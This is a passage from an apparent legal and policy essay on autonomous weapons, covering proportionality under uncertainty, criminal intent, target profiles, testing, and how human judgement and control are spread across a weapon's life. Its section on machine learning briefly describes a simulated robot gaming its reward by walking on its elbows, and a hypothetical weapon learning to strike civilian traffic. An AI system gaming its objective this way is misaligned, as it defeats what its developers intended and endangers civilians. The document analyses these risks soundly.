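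The judges then split three to two over what followed from the error. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the finding of unlawful shelling had rested heavily on the 200-metre analysis. Theodor Meron, Patrick Robinson and Mehmet Güney held that the finding could not be upheld without it, and that the convictions therefore had to be reversed. The ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Acquits and Orders Release of Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) records the dissents of Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar. Agius complained that the majority had examined the evidence piece by piece instead of as a whole. IWPR quoted Pocar as saying that "the paucity of the legal analysis" raised more questions than it answered.

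The formula for circular scatter shows why the accuracy of the guns mattered so much. If gunners fire 900 shells at one target with a CEP of 60 metres, probably none will land more than 200 metres away. With a CEP of 100 metres, about 56 will. Fifty impacts at that distance would therefore be strong evidence against the first crew but not against the second. The appeal judges were right to question the basis for the 200-metre standard, but they did not replace it, so commanders still have no set figure for how large a miss the law tolerates.

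The same judgement also made the rule about hindsight less clear. The trial chamber had found that firing twelve shells at the Knin apartment building where Martić lived was disproportionate. The appeal majority rejected this finding, partly because the trial judges had not established what damage or casualties resulted. That objection is hard to reconcile with Galić, in which the question was what the attacker could have expected.

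### Two certain deaths or a small chance of forty

The phrase "may be expected" is hardest to apply when the harm is unlikely but would be terrible. Suppose that if the commander hits the truck where it stands now, she is certain to kill two civilians in the house next door. If she waits and hits it at a crossroads, she has a 5% chance of killing forty civilians on a passing bus and a 95% chance of harming none. Both strikes have the same expected number of civilian deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability), since 0.05 × 40 = 2. Does the law treat them alike?

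The Protocol contains no answer, and scholars have not agreed on one. One approach is to count any harm that meets a threshold of certainty for the attacker and ignore the rest. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to follow this approach, but they reject it, arguing that it neither reflects how armies choose targets nor strikes the right balance. Another approach is to weight each harm by its probability. The table compares the two, assuming for simplicity that destroying the truck would justify up to five civilian deaths and that the threshold is "more likely than not".

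| Possible harm | Deaths counted above the threshold | Deaths weighted by probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 deaths, certain | 2 (lawful) | 2 (lawful) |
| 40 deaths, 5% chance | 0 (lawful) | 2 (lawful) |
| 40 deaths, 40% chance | 0 (lawful) | 16 (unlawful) |
| 8 deaths, 60% chance | 8 (unlawful) | 4.8 (lawful) |

The third row seems to me decisive against this threshold, which would let the commander disregard a 40% chance of killing a busload of people. A lower threshold would still let the commander disregard any risk that fell just below it. The ICRC would count the passengers in either case, since a bus at a crossroads is reasonably foreseeable, but it offers no formula for how much weight to give them.

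Weighting by probability makes the two strikes equal, which isn't obviously right either. If the army makes twenty strikes of the first kind, forty civilians will die. If it makes twenty of the second kind, there is a 36% chance that no civilian will die and a 26% chance that at least eighty will. A government might reasonably fear the second policy more, though a family in the house next door would disagree. Schmitt and Schauss's case against a threshold doesn't settle whether the strikes should count as equal, because someone can accept that small risks count and still give extra weight to disasters.

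The duty to take precautions solves part of the problem. If the commander can let the bus pass first, she must wait, however small she thinks the risk is. But Article 57 also requires her to choose the method that minimises civilian harm, and if she has only these two options, she needs to know which would harm civilians less.

### The ICRC's reading for autonomous weapons

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC argues that each time the weapon selects and engages something, this is an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. The user must therefore assess the attack before activation and ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

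According to the ICRC, users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. For example, a user may not release a weapon designed to target a type of troop carrier where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. She also may not release it without knowing what else could trigger it. The ICRC compares using a weapon one doesn't understand to "blind firing". Releasing the weapon without this knowledge is a breach even if it happens to hit only troop carriers.

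The ICRC also argues that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate with one another, and that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It observes that a swarm's performance "cannot be absolutely known" and that users would have to rely on probability distributions. As stated, the point about probability would also count against ordinary artillery shells, because commanders know their accuracy only as a probability distribution. The better objection is that nobody may have a trustworthy distribution for a swarm, particularly if its behaviour changes after testing or depends on what the enemy does.

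Lawyers also disagree about whether good predictions are enough. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found that some think the law is concerned only with effects, while others think it also requires people to make the evaluations. Suppose a computer forecast civilian casualties more accurately than any officer. If only effects matter, an army could let the computer decide whether an attack was proportionate. On the other view, an officer would still have to decide, even if her judgement were worse than the computer's.

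The ICRC takes the second view, and points out that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The wording supports this view, since machines have no legal duties, but it shows only that people must answer for the assessment. It is harder to say how much of it they may hand to a machine, and Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the law gives no general answer.

### When accepting a risk is a crime

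An army can break these rules without any of its members committing a war crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Suppose an officer plans to use an autonomous weapon to destroy army lorries in an industrial district. She knows from tests that in places like this it hits a civilian lorry on one release in five. She releases it anyway, hoping that won't happen, and it kills a delivery driver.

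A prosecutor could rely on Galić, in which the ICTY held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, though not through mere negligence. The officer knew the risk and released the weapon anyway. But the prosecution must also show that she made civilians the object of the attack, and she was targeting army lorries. To convict her, judges would have to treat the release as, in effect, an attack on civilians. This is easier when a weapon can't hit a specific target, like the Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb, than when it picks the right target four times out of five. If the charge is a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must prove that she knew of circumstances giving rise to an expectation of excessive civilian casualties.

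The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes conviction harder. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga read this as covering someone who foresees a risk and accepts it. In 2009, another pre-trial chamber rejected that reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. It held that recklessness is not enough and that the accused must have seen the consequence as virtually certain. The court's later judgments have followed this stricter standard.

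Some lawyers still argue that recklessness should suffice for attacks on civilians. They rely on the words "unless otherwise provided" in the ICC statute, and on the Additional Protocol's use of "wilfully" for the corresponding crime. But the statute defines the crime as "intentionally directing" attacks, which is hard to read as including recklessness. The Case Matrix Network tentatively concludes much the same about attacks on protected buildings, for which recklessness "may be insufficient". The statute is even stricter about disproportionate attacks, because the attacker must know that the attack will cause "clearly" excessive harm, and the Protocol's rule does not include the word "clearly".

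A one-in-five risk is far below virtual certainty, so on the prevailing reading the officer would probably escape conviction at the ICC. If she releases the weapon twenty times, the chance that it hits at least one civilian lorry is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the twenty releases are one attack, she knew that it would almost certainly hit a civilian lorry. If every engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC says, none of her attacks carried more than a one-in-five risk. Treating engagements separately protects civilians by making users assess every strike, but it could also make a conviction harder. The ICRC's paper sets accountability aside, and no international court has yet tried such a case.

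The Protocol also makes superiors responsible if they fail to stop breaches by people under their control. This might apply to the general who let the officer carry on, but not to the officer, because a weapon is not her subordinate. Her state is easier to hold responsible than she is, because Article 91 makes it answerable for everything the members of its armed forces do. If the release broke the Protocol, the state may have to pay compensation even if no one is guilty of a crime.

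## What changes when a weapon selects its own target?

The officer in the industrial district knew that her weapon hit a civilian lorry on one release in five. Few real officers would have such a figure. When a weapon selects its own target, the outcome depends on both how well the weapon works and what happens to be in the area. Testers can measure its performance only where they test it.

### From activation to impact

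Suppose the commander who was watching the truck loses sight of it. She knows the mortar team is somewhere in a valley of ten square kilometres, and she has a drone that can search for trucks of that model and dive onto one. She marks the valley on a map, sets a limit of one hour and activates the drone. Its camera passes over fields, roads and farmyards while its software compares each object with a stored description of the truck. When an object matches closely enough, the drone attacks it without anyone checking the match first.

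The stored description is a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that triggers the weapon to apply force. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) uses this concept to divide weapons into two broad classes. Guns, shells and ordinary bombs apply force to a "where and when". They need no description of the target because a person has judged that it will be at a certain place at a certain time. Mines, some guided missiles and the commander's drone apply force to a "what". The commander supplies the target profile and the outer limits, and the surroundings determine where and when the weapon applies force.

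This makes the location of the strike harder to predict. If the commander fires a shell with a CEP of 10 metres, it will almost certainly land within 30 metres of the point she chose, and she can consider who is inside that circle. The drone may strike wherever in the valley it finds a match, and the valley is about 3,500 times as large as the circle. Most of the valley is in no danger, since nothing there looks like a truck, and the drone may hit what it attacks more precisely than the shell would. But the commander doesn't know which farmyard to check for children, and she has no aimpoint from which to start the usual collateral damage estimate.

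She also doesn't know when the strike will happen, and a good deal can change in an hour. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, acknowledges that even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire.

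### What a target profile leaves out

A landmine's pressure plate is about the simplest target profile there is. An anti-personnel mine may explode under a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Its designers had enemy soldiers in mind, but the profile also covers farmers, sheep and most children over two. A person on foot won't set off an anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms, but someone driving a tractor will. Article 36 draws the profile and the intended targets as two overlapping circles, and the danger lies where the profile extends beyond the intended targets.

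Designers can make the profile narrower, but the weapon will then miss more of its intended targets. If the drone requires a perfect match, a tarpaulin or a coat of mud may hide the truck, but if it accepts a loose match, it may attack a removal van. Designers face the same trade-off with other weapons in service, which detect the shape of a heat source, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

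Better sensors can't solve the whole problem, because they can't detect everything that makes an object a lawful target. The truck is a military objective because a mortar team uses it. A truck of the same model in the next village may carry vegetables, and no description of shape and heat will distinguish the two. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as warships and missiles, from ordinary objects that become military through their use. It argues that identifying the latter depends on cues "ill-suited to generalized target profiles".

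This helps to explain which of these weapons armies have. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 SIPRI survey that found 49 existing autonomous weapons. They generally attack objects with distinctive signatures, and are mostly used to shoot down incoming projectiles such as mortar bombs, which few civilian objects resemble in flight.

### Reliability, predictability and understandability

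The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without failures or unintended effects. Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in particular circumstances. The ICRC distinguishes between predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the weapon works, and in a broad sense, knowing the outcome. A landmine can be highly reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, but it is very unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it.

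Understandability is whether people can grasp why a system produces its output. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, combined it with predictability, so that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A commander may have one without the other. If she has seen a system correctly identify tanks a thousand times in the desert, she can predict the next result there without knowing how the system does it. But she can't predict how well it will work in a forest, because she doesn't know whether its success depended on the sand.

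A weapon can also pass its tests and then do something quite different in a new place without malfunctioning. Suppose a weapon's profile matches 95% of the army lorries it encounters and 2% of the civilian ones. The testers try it on a range with equal numbers of each, but the officer then releases it in the industrial district, where civilian lorries outnumber army lorries a hundred to one.

| Place | Army lorries | Civilian lorries | Army lorries matched (average) | Civilian lorries matched (average) | Civilian share of matches |
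| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test range | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Industrial district | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |

The weapon is equally good at telling lorries apart in both places. But if it attacks the first match it finds, it will nearly always be right on the range and will probably be wrong in the district. An officer who knew both error rates and had counted the traffic could work this out and decide not to launch the weapon, but one who knew only that it had been right 98% of the time in tests would greatly overestimate its accuracy in the district.

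The error rates may change as well. Testers who measured the 2% on clean lorries in summer don't know what it will be in snow. According to the ICRC, testers cannot try every input a system might meet, or even know what share they have covered. Simulations add more cases, but someone has to think of them and reproduce them faithfully. In war, an opponent will also want the weapon to fail. The ICRC describes research in which a few small stickers made an image-recognition system for cars read a stop sign as a speed limit. An army that expects such drones will paint its lorries, build decoys and park among civilian vehicles.

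The United States takes a fairly similar position. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) warns that a weapon may create unanticipated problems if troops use it in ways its developers and testers did not contemplate. The paper gives the example of troops using a system to find previously unknown targets when it was meant to home in on a target the operator had already identified.

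### What machine learning and swarms add

These difficulties can all arise without artificial intelligence. Many existing air defence systems fire at anything that moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. A commander can read this fixed rule and work out what else might satisfy it.

With machine learning, developers supply examples and the software builds its own profile from them. Nobody writes down the conditions for a match, and possibly nobody could. The ICRC gives the example of an algorithm trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or may label an empty chair as a cat. Similarly, if most of the training pictures show army lorries on muddy tracks, the software may use the mud to identify a lorry. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled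 as a rifle. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these particular mistakes may have disappeared, but a commander can't infer from that improvement which mistakes remain.

Moyes (2019) therefore proposed prohibiting systems whose profiles come from machine learning "such that commanders do not know the actual characteristics" that trigger force. A serious objection is that this ban could leave civilians facing a worse weapon, because a heat sensor that can't distinguish a tank from a bus is easy to understand, while a learned profile that almost always distinguishes them may be completely opaque. In Moyes's favour, a commander who knows that the heat sensor confuses the two can keep it away from bus routes. With the learned profile she has only an error rate, which may not hold outside the test conditions, and she doesn't know what to keep it away from. The objection is strongest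 where the army has tested the learned profile in conditions very like those of the attack.

Some software learns by trial and error to meet a goal that its developers set. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that developers rewarded for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. It met this goal by flipping over and walking on its elbows. A weapon rewarded for the number of vehicles it hits per hour might learn to attack traffic on busy roads, including civilian vehicles.

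If a weapon keeps adjusting its target profile after deployment, earlier tests become unreliable because the weapon that attacks is no longer the one that testers approved. Most civilian systems finish their training before anyone uses them, partly because combining training and use produces more errors. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concludes that learning in the field makes prior checks meaningless and that the link between human intent and outcome "would effectively be severed". An army can avoid this problem by freezing the software before release and repeating the tests after every update, but this makes it slower to respond when the enemy changes its camouflage.

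In a swarm, the machines also react to one another. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testers soon cannot try every combination. The ICRC warns that a swarm may behave in ways nobody would have foreseen from studying one machine. It points to automated trading systems, which have caused "flash crashes" that the traders overseeing them could not predict or stop in time.

In principle, a swarm could also reduce mistakes if an army required two drones to agree on a target before either attacked. If each drone has a 2% chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for an army one, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.04%. But two drones with the same software, looking at the same lorry in the same light, are likely to make the same mistake, so the chance may be close to 2%. If the drones share their findings without checking them, one false match could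 lead the whole swarm to attack a delivery yard.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

In its 2018 ethics report, the ICRC argues that choosing a target differs from describing one. A commander choosing a target orders an attack on a specific armoured vehicle, "at the corner of that street", now, whereas a commander activating an autonomous weapon orders an attack on vehicles that fit a signature, somewhere within a set area and at some point in a set period of minutes or hours. On this view, the second commander's intent does not extend to each individual attack. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) takes the same position, attributing the legal and ethical problems of these weapons to the fact that sensor processing, rather than the user, determines the exact object, time and place of each attack.

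The ICRC also makes a moral argument that does not depend on how predictable the weapon's effects are. A person looking at an enemy soldier may decide not to shoot even though the soldier is a lawful target, whereas the weapon attacks once it detects a match with its target signature. An investigator can later explain that the soldier died because he matched the signature, but perhaps cannot give anyone's reason for thinking he should die at that moment.

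The United States replied in 2018 that what matters is whether force carries out commanders' intentions, and that autonomous functions can do this better than manual control. It pointed to a system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system carries out the pilot's intention. This is a good example, but pilots almost always want to avoid the ground, so engineers can build that intention in beforehand, whereas a commander's wishes about whom to bomb depend on facts that may change by the minute.

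Guided bombs are the best evidence for the American view. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) describes the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The guidance brought the effects closer to what the commanders intended and spared anyone living nearby many stray bombs. But people chose the bridge, and a laser-guided bomb follows the laser spot its users keep on the target. The ICRC doesn't count such a weapon as autonomous, so the example shows the value of accuracy against a target people have chosen but offers little evidence about weapons that select their own.

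The same American paper has a more relevant example, the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles, without a person choosing each one. The Americans were comparing it with an ordinary cluster bomb, and the sensors probably do make it safer for civilians than that. It may not be safer than a missile fired at one tank that somebody is watching.

A loitering munition that hunts radars is a harder case for both sides. It circles over an area until it detects a certain kind of radar signal, then dives on the source. According to the ICRC, its user does not know which radar it will attack, or where, or whether civilians are nearby. The United States would answer that military radars can emit frequencies that civilian objects generally do not. If the commander wants to destroy any enemy air defence radar in the valley, and the munition destroys one, it has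 done what she intended. That answer is convincing about the radar, but less so about the block of flats beside it. A commander aiming a guided bomb at the same radar could have seen the flats and waited, or decided that the attack wasn't worth it. With the munition, she has to make that assessment for every place in the valley where a radar might be.

The ICRC's distinction is also hard to apply in some cases. A munition that may search only within 50 metres of a radar the commander has already located, and only for ten seconds, hardly differs from a homing missile. As the search area grows to ten square kilometres and the time to six hours, the outcome becomes steadily less certain, but the uncertainty never suddenly changes in nature. Artillery can be uncertain in a similar way, since gunners who shell a wood don't choose which soldiers inside it they hit. The 2018 American paper on human-machine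 interaction likens an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on the same area.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. In its 2019 paper, the United States treated as a separate category the use of a weapon against targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating it, citing anti-tank mines and systems that shoot down incoming rockets as examples. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) then proposed that states accept such use as lawful even where the operator has "not expressly intended to strike a specific target". The usual rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would still apply. The United States therefore accepts that the user has not picked the target, but denies that this alone makes the attack unlawful.

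On effects, the American position seems stronger. Uncertainty about effects is a matter of degree, and limits on area, duration and targets can greatly reduce it. But better prediction doesn't change whether a person decided to attack a particular object, which is a yes-or-no question. How much that matters depends on the target. Hardly anyone minds that no human chose the incoming rocket. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that target people, and that concern would remain even if the weapon never hit a civilian. An American might still object that human judgement entered earlier, when people decided what the weapon should look for and built this into its target profile and software.

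### Evidence from the battlefield

According to the ICRC's 2026 position paper, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with mines the main exception. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving towards a wider range of targets and situations, including more offensive uses of loitering munitions. A good safety record around a warship would be weak evidence that these newer uses are safe, for the same reason that results from the test range misled the officer in the industrial district.

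The war in Ukraine has produced claims of success but little evidence from which to calculate an error rate. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, retold a New Scientist report of an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, said that the drones entered a designated area, lost contact with their operators, and then searched for and attacked targets without human intervention. The developers later reported destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area. But on a front line full of artillery and other drones, wreckage is weak evidence of what caused it, and it does not show how many drones hit nothing or hit the wrong thing. According to the same account, such technology is not in wide use.

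Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a success by a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people. This shows that a drone can select and strike its own target, but very little about how often it would go wrong, since even a drone that fails 95% of the time could succeed on a single attempt. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than 1% of its attacks, testers would need about 300 attacks in similar conditions without a wrong target.

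These accounts omit how many drones the users released, how many attacked something, and how many attacked something they shouldn't have. Even a published hit rate wouldn't show what the other drones hit. If 80 of 100 drones hit army vehicles, the other 20 may have crashed into trees or into ambulances, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether the weapon is lawful to use near a town.

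Developers are getting more realistic training data. According to Сизов, the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library. This should help software recognise vehicles in bad weather and over rough ground. It may help less in a busy city, because front-line footage probably shows little everyday civilian traffic. UNIDIR has warned that poor or biased data can make military AI behave unpredictably and cause harm.

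УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from a Ukrainian news agency, reports that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether. Jamming is among the strongest of these incentives, because a drone that can select its own target remains useful after it loses its link to the operator. Losing the link also cuts off the video that would have shown what the drone struck. The United States has suggested that automatic logs could help investigators to reconstruct such attacks, but a drone that dives into its target usually destroys its log.

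## How does human judgement enter a weapon?

Many people have made decisions that affect which truck the drone in the valley attacks, although nobody chooses the particular truck. An engineer set how closely a truck must match the target profile, a lawyer approved the drone for certain uses, and the commander marked the valley on a map. Each of them exercised judgement, which means assessing a situation and deciding what should happen. Control is how a decision like this changes what the weapon does.

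A person can have either judgement or control without the other. If a commander decides that a drone must stay out of a village, but the drone cannot be given a boundary, her judgement makes no difference to the strike. An operator who steers a missile onto whatever the screen highlights, without considering what it is, has excellent control of the missile but uses hardly any judgement.

Perhaps the clearest official statement of the relationship between human judgement and weapons is in the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, sent in 2024. The British government wants qualified and authorised people to use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what such a system does and its effects. Two British defence scientists, Boardman and McNeish, quote a similar description from a NATO research group in *Context Appropriate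 Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. It says people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. This description covers future effects as well as immediate ones, so a person can exercise this kind of control long before the strike.

### Where states drew the line

The CCW expert group discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" at an online meeting on 28 May 2025. Several states said that judgement and control were different, but they drew the line between them in different places (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*).

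| State | Judgement | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | Deciding when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon | Operating the weapon directly, with human oversight throughout targeting |
| United Kingdom | Deciding, or forming an objective opinion about, what action to take | The means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life and controlling its effects in use |
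| Australia | Decisions by commanders and others in the chain of command, such as whether to use this weapon in this operation | Measures that determine the weapon's effects, including design, testing and set parameters |
| Mexico | Legal and ethical evaluation, first of the weapon in general and then of its use in a particular context | Power over the operation and especially the effects, including the ability to deactivate the weapon or step in |

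Brazil called the two notions different but interlinked. Germany said that control is more than technical and includes an element of judgement, because people control the algorithms and operations.

Under the British and Australian wording, the engineer who set the drone's matching threshold was exercising control, since both countries include measures taken during development. Under South Africa's wording he wasn't, because he never operated the weapon or oversaw an attack. Australia describes judgement as something that commanders and others in the chain of command do, so the engineer oddly seems to control the weapon's effects without contributing any judgement. Germany avoids this problem by making judgement part of control, but that makes it harder to describe the operator who has a perfect link to the missile and doesn't think about where he sends it.

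The United States opposed combining the two terms "in a single package", arguing that states already interpret them differently, as the table shows. Britain's version seems the most useful of the four because it doesn't tie judgement to a particular rank or moment, so it can cover engineers as well as commanders.

### From the first requirement to the strike

In 2018 the chair of the Geneva talks drew a diagram of the phases in a weapon's life when people might exercise control. Delegates called it the "sunrise" diagram. Acheson (2018) reports in *Human control for human rights* that Britain submitted a paper that August, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which added national policies at the beginning and the assessment of battle damage and lessons learned at the end. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six such "touch points", from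 political direction before development to assessment after use.

Australia followed in 2019 with a paper describing a "system of control" in nine stages. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, illustrates the system with an ordinary rifle. Before a soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it works, lawyers have confirmed that its expected use is lawful, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have limited when he may shoot. Armies therefore already control weapons in stages, but with an autonomous weapon, more of the outcome depends on the early stages.

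Officials first write down what the drone must do. If they ask for one that accepts a boundary and a time limit, a commander will be able to set both years later, but if they don't, she can't make up for the omission by being careful. The NATO group drafted model requirements for this stage, one of which is that a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with its own figure. Ten seconds and ten minutes would produce very different weapons, so whoever chooses the figure is judging how much thought should go into an attack.

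Engineers then choose the matching threshold. The weapon released in the industrial district matched 95% of army lorries and 2% of civilian ones, and about 68% of its matches there were civilian. Suppose the engineers could have chosen a stricter setting that matched 80% of army lorries and 0.1% of civilian ones. Among 5 army lorries and 500 civilian ones, it would match an average of 4 army lorries and 0.5 civilian ones. The civilian share of matches would fall to about 11%, but the weapon would miss one army lorry in five instead of one in twenty.

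Whether that is a good exchange depends on how badly the army needs to destroy the lorries and how much danger to civilian drivers it will accept. An engineer choosing the setting may not realise that he is deciding this. On the test range, with 50 lorries of each kind, the loose setting classifies 96.5% of them correctly and the strict one about 90%. If he goes by that score, he will pick the setting that is far more dangerous to civilian drivers in the district.

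If the software learns its target profile from examples, someone has to label those examples. A contractor might look at a photograph of a pickup with four young men in the back and mark it "military" or "civilian". If the contractors mark most such pickups as military, the software will probably learn to do the same, even though no officer ordered attacks on pickups carrying young men. Ireland raised a similar concern in 2018, warning that programming could carry social bias, including gender bias, into a weapon.

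Testers decide where to try the drone and what counts as a pass. For a bullet, as Sanders points out, they can count how often it lands within a certain distance of the target. For an autonomous weapon, they have to judge several things separately, such as whether it identifies the right objects and whether it can call off a strike when something else comes within range of the explosion. Boardman and McNeish also want testers to check whether trained users can control the system in every setting where the army intends to use it.

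Lawyers can shape a weapon more if they see it early. According to the UK Ministry of Defence (2016), British reviews generally take place when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished equipment enters service. A lawyer can still ask for a different design at the first review, but one who sees only the finished weapon can do little more than approve it, refuse it or restrict its use. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that one late review suits traditional weapons, but an autonomous weapon may need repeated reviews throughout its life.

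If the lawyer approves the drone for open country only, that decision protects nobody in the village unless someone turns it into an order or a software lock. Sanders argues that states still need to specify how later stages will enforce limits set at earlier ones. Experience with cluster munitions is discouraging. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls that defenders of these weapons often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, and that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

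Political leaders and senior commanders write the rules of engagement, which might limit who may activate the drone and what it may attack. When planning the mission, the commander chooses the valley, the hour and the number of strikes to allow. Richard Moyes of Article 36 found that British policy already relied on such limits and on limits to the target profile (Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?*).

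At activation, the commander decides whether to release this drone here, today. She relies on all the earlier decisions, including many that nobody has told her about, such as how the contractor labelled the pickups. After that, an operator may be able to watch and intervene, if the interface shows him enough. But Boardman and McNeish note that supervision may be impossible if an enemy jams the link, the weapon has to react too quickly, or one person has too many weapons to watch. If investigators find afterwards that the drone hit a milk lorry, engineers can change the threshold before the next release.

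Dividing the work like this creates a risk that everyone relies on somebody else to catch mistakes. If eight people each have a 2% chance of letting a serious mistake through, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Sanders argues that armies need to know how each risk they accept adds to the total, and must say clearly who is responsible for what. Otherwise each person may assume that legal compliance is "someone else's problem". Britain insists that spreading control across a weapon's life does not shift command accountability onto developers, but that developers must give commanders a weapon they can rely on in a way that supports that accountability.

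### Control by design and control in use

The British and Australian papers arrange control by time. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers, proposed a simpler division between control by design, which concerns how a weapon works in general, and control in use, which concerns what people do with it in a particular place. Asaro welcomed this division on behalf of the robot arms committee. Moyes (2019), in *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons*, gave examples of each. A target profile that a commander can understand, and that doesn't change after release, belongs to control by design. Limits on how long and over what area the weapon operates belong to control in use, because they let the commander judge what is likely to happen there.

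In a statement to the Geneva talks, iPRAW compared two defensive systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming shells, and the other also fires back at the place they came from. Good design and continued supervision could provide enough control over the first, since an incoming shell is a danger wherever it came from. Before the second fires back, somebody has to find out what is around the mortar and make a legal judgement, because it may be in a school playground. The designers can't make that judgement in advance because they don't know where the mortar will be.

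### Is software a form of human control?

In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not speak for the organisation, the legal researcher Tim McFarland argued that people control an autonomous weapon through its software, whether or not anyone is watching. He describes such a weapon as one connected to a computer running software that people wrote. Barring malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to its surroundings. Because a computer cannot make decisions in the sense that a person does, he thinks much of the debate wrongly assumes that a machine takes a decision away from a person.

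On this view, an army that chooses an autonomous weapon is replacing a decision that a person makes "live" during the attack with a procedure that people defined earlier, not with a machine's decision. McFarland accepts that this may change the kind of decision a commander makes. The commander may still pick individual targets, or may set something more like a policy and leave the software to apply it.

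The United States took a similar position in its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction. Its rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" reflects a deliberate choice to allow weapons that engineers have programmed to make targeting "decisions". The United States added that the machine itself need not assess whether something is a military objective, because people can ensure lawful use in other ways.

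McFarland is right that responsibility for a strike doesn't pass to a computer, and that it is misleading to talk as if the drone formed its own judgements about trucks. But his argument shows only that the drone's behaviour has a human origin. Suppose the engineer who wrote the matching rule retired three years ago and doesn't know that there is a war in the valley. The drone's behaviour still reflects his judgement about what such trucks look like, but he never made a judgement about this valley or the people in it. A mine's designer also decides how much weight should set it off, and few people would say that this puts the mine under adequate human control.

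McFarland answers the mine example by distinguishing control from meaningful control, which he thinks depends on the combined effect of the software, any live human input and every other measure. To him, meaningful control is whatever it takes to make an operation follow the commander's intent and the law. This may or may not require a person who can intervene during the attack. His view is consistent with a mine being badly controlled and with banning it.

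The argument is harder to sustain for software that learns. One reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learned later. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what it could learn and verify in advance that anything it learned would be acceptable. He admitted that some questions remained open, including whether lawyers would have to review every significant new behaviour or could review the learning process once. Another reader asked whether a programmer's choice of software design corresponds to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. With a learned profile it corresponds only loosely, because the programmer has chosen the examples and the method but may not know what rule the software derived from them.

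### How early can someone make the judgement?

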